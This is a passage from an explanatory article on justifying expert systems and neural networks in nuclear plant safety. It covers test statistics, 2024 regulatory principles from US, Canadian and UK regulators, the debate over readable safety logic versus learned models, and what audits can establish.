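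The tests also have to resemble real demands. If 1 per cent of real demands involved a failed sensor, for example, and the program gave the wrong answer in 5 per cent of those, its failure rate would be at least 5 in 10,000, five times the limit in the last row of the table. The program could still pass all 30,000 tests if the testers never simulated a failed sensor.

For some jobs, a plant has plenty of real cases on which to test a system. Uhrig describes a Westinghouse expert system that interpreted electrical inspections of steam generator tubes. One steam generator has about 45 miles of tubing, and inspecting it takes some 60,000 judgements. A single inspection could therefore provide enough test cases, if specialists checked the system's answers. But the tubes in one steam generator have the same age and water chemistry, so good results there would be weaker evidence of how the system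 would perform at another plant.

EPRI's Reactor Emergency Action Level Monitor classified events into four official levels of emergency. Uhrig reports that it performed well when it ran alongside normal operations at Indian Point 2, near New York. Normal operation is a good test of whether such a program raises false alarms, but because accidents are rare, it provides little or no test of whether the program would miss a real emergency.

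The same arithmetic applies to learned models. Each simulated run counts as one test, however many samples it contains. If a network correctly diagnosed all 20 runs of one CPR1000 accident, none of which it had trained on, and the runs were representative of that accident, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

### What regulators ask of learned models

The project summary of the 1995 guidelines extends them to neural networks, on the grounds that much of any AI system is ordinary code. The code that runs a network is ordinary, but the network's knowledge is in its weights, which contain no rules to check for conflicts. Test accidents work equally well for rule-based programs and neural networks because, as Mirsky and colleagues observe, such tests don't depend on how the software works inside.

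Regulators returned to the subject in the 2020s. In March 2022 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) set up an informal partnership on new technologies, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. In September 2024 they published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) calls these the first principles for nuclear AI that regulators from different countries produced together.

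A briefing from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024) lists the paper's main subjects. Developers should use existing engineering principles for safety and security, consider the people and organisations that will use the system, and plan how AI fits into the plant's other systems. They should also manage the software from design to use, and document why it is safe and secure. According to NucNet, the regulators think success will depend on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI.

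The paper also covers how to manage a system according to the consequences of its failure and how independently it acts, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports. This develops the idea behind the three classes of 1995. The examples below are invented:

| | A person decides | The software acts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has minor consequences | An assistant finds the manual for an office heater | A robot photographs an empty storeroom |
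| Failure has serious consequences | A program suggests a diagnosis during an accident | A program moves a power reactor's main control rods |

The boundary between the two columns can shift once a system is in use. If a crew accepts every diagnosis without checking it, the program in the lower left has nearly as much influence as if it acted alone.

None of this is binding, because CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that their paper contains neither requirements nor guidance. They add that any later guidance or rules will go through each agency's usual process "if needed", so in 2024 they had not committed to writing special rules for AI.

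US regulations require quality assurance for safety-related equipment and software, whatever method the software uses. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can make a change without asking the NRC first only if the change meets a list of criteria, such as not causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. A document search tool can meet such criteria much more easily than a program that controls equipment. UK law more broadly requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and leaves them to justify how.

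The ONR has also tried a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and developers work through a possible use of a technology before anyone applies to adopt it. In 2023 it published the results of an AI pilot with the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator. Developers in a sandbox learn early what evidence an inspector would want, but taking part doesn't give a plant permission to use the system.

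The NRC was still preparing for applications in 2024. Its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a meeting on how existing regulations apply to AI, held partly to prepare for future safety reviews. Its *AI Workshops* announces a later meeting, the sixth in the series, on the agency's AI strategy, its own use of AI and the industry's plans. Companies can learn about the regulator's thinking at these meetings, but the meetings create no obligations.

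In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much wider change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that combines decades of modernisation in one rule. The proposal has no legal force until the NRC adopts a final version. Once it does, software in a reactor's safety case will have to fit the new licensing process, even if no clause mentions AI.

The IAEA publishes advice for governments and companies that becomes binding only where a country adopts it in its own rules. The contributors to the IAEA's 1988 meeting saw no benefit in recommending one standard approach for expert systems, because countries were at different stages with both nuclear power and computing. They did not expect expert systems to change the proven ways of making plants safe. They thought the technology's future in the industry might depend on finding adequate ways to justify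 the software.

### Must safety logic be readable?

The main dispute is over what counts as adequate justification. On one view, a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor, should use only logic that people can inspect. For example, a circuit might trip the reactor when at least two of three pressure sensors read low. An engineer can check all eight of its possible states in a minute. Nobody can inspect a neural network's weights in this way, and testing can show only that its failure rate is below some limit, not that it has no dangerous faults.

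Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply a similar principle to robots. In earlier work with representatives of the ONR, they had argued that the parts of a robot that act independently should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. A program made of explicit beliefs, goals and plans chooses where the rover goes. Learned models do only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images.

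This design allows two checks. Software called a model checker can examine every decision the program could make and prove that a stated property always holds. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a certain place. The program tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports which rule prevents it, for example that the place is too close to a storage drum. The answer comes from the same reasoning that controls the rover, which is an advantage over after-the-fact explanations of neural networks. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system when they described it.

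A proof of this kind covers what the program does with its beliefs, but not whether the beliefs are true. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest proving, for example, that the rover will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal. If the camera's learned model fails to recognise a drum, the rover may drive into it while following every rule. Readable logic reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but in this design somebody still has to justify the learned part by testing it.

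The opposing view is that engineers can justify a learned component by its measured performance if they also monitor it and give the plant an independent protection system. Plants already accept pumps and sensors largely on test evidence, without proof that they can never fail. A learned model may also do some jobs better than any rules people could write, and refusing to use it makes the plant less safe if the alternative makes more mistakes.

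Adding an independent protection system reduces the number of tests needed. If a learned controller fails dangerously on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, and a separate protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, both fail together on fewer than 1 in 100,000, provided their failures are unrelated. Testing them separately takes about 3,300 failure-free runs, compared with about 300,000 for testing them together. Each separate result has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90 per cent.

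The calculation holds only if the failures are unrelated. If both systems use the same pressure sensor, and it fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. Physical separation like that at PUR-1 stops a controller's bad commands from reaching the protection system, but it doesn't help if both systems rely on the same faulty reading.

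Even a monitor that detects every unfamiliar input also has limits. It can switch the learned component off, but that is safe only if the plant can manage without the component. A person can take over from a controller that makes small adjustments to power, but a learned model that decides when to start emergency cooling can't simply be switched off during an accident.

The two views therefore lead to the same conclusion in many practical cases. Someone who insists on readable safety logic can accept a learned controller if a readable protection system can overrule it. The views differ when the plant would depend on the learned model to prevent an accident. The evidence for the model would then have to come from thousands of realistic accidents, mostly simulated, and the case for using it would depend on how much people trust the simulator.

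### What an audit can establish

An auditor can get different kinds of evidence from different systems:

| System | What an audit can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system based on procedures | Each rule matches an approved step; the rules have no conflicts of the kinds checked; the trace shows why advice appeared | Whether the procedure suits an accident its writers did not foresee |
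| Expert system based on a specialist's judgement | The rules are consistent, and the specialist or other experts agree with them | Whether the experts are right, and what they left out |
| Diagnosis from physical laws | The equations are correct, and the plant diagram matches the pipes | Which of several faults caused the same readings |
| Neural network | Where the training data came from, and how often the network failed on separate tests | How it will respond to conditions that the tests did not cover |
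| Document assistant | Whether the cited passages support a sample of its answers | Whether the next answer is right, or omits an important document |

Each audit applies to one version of the system, so engineers have to repeat it after they change a rule or retrain a network. A company that supplies a language model over the internet may also update it without any action by the plant. The plant would need a contract that fixes the version, or at least requires notice of each update, so staff can repeat the tests before relying on the new version.
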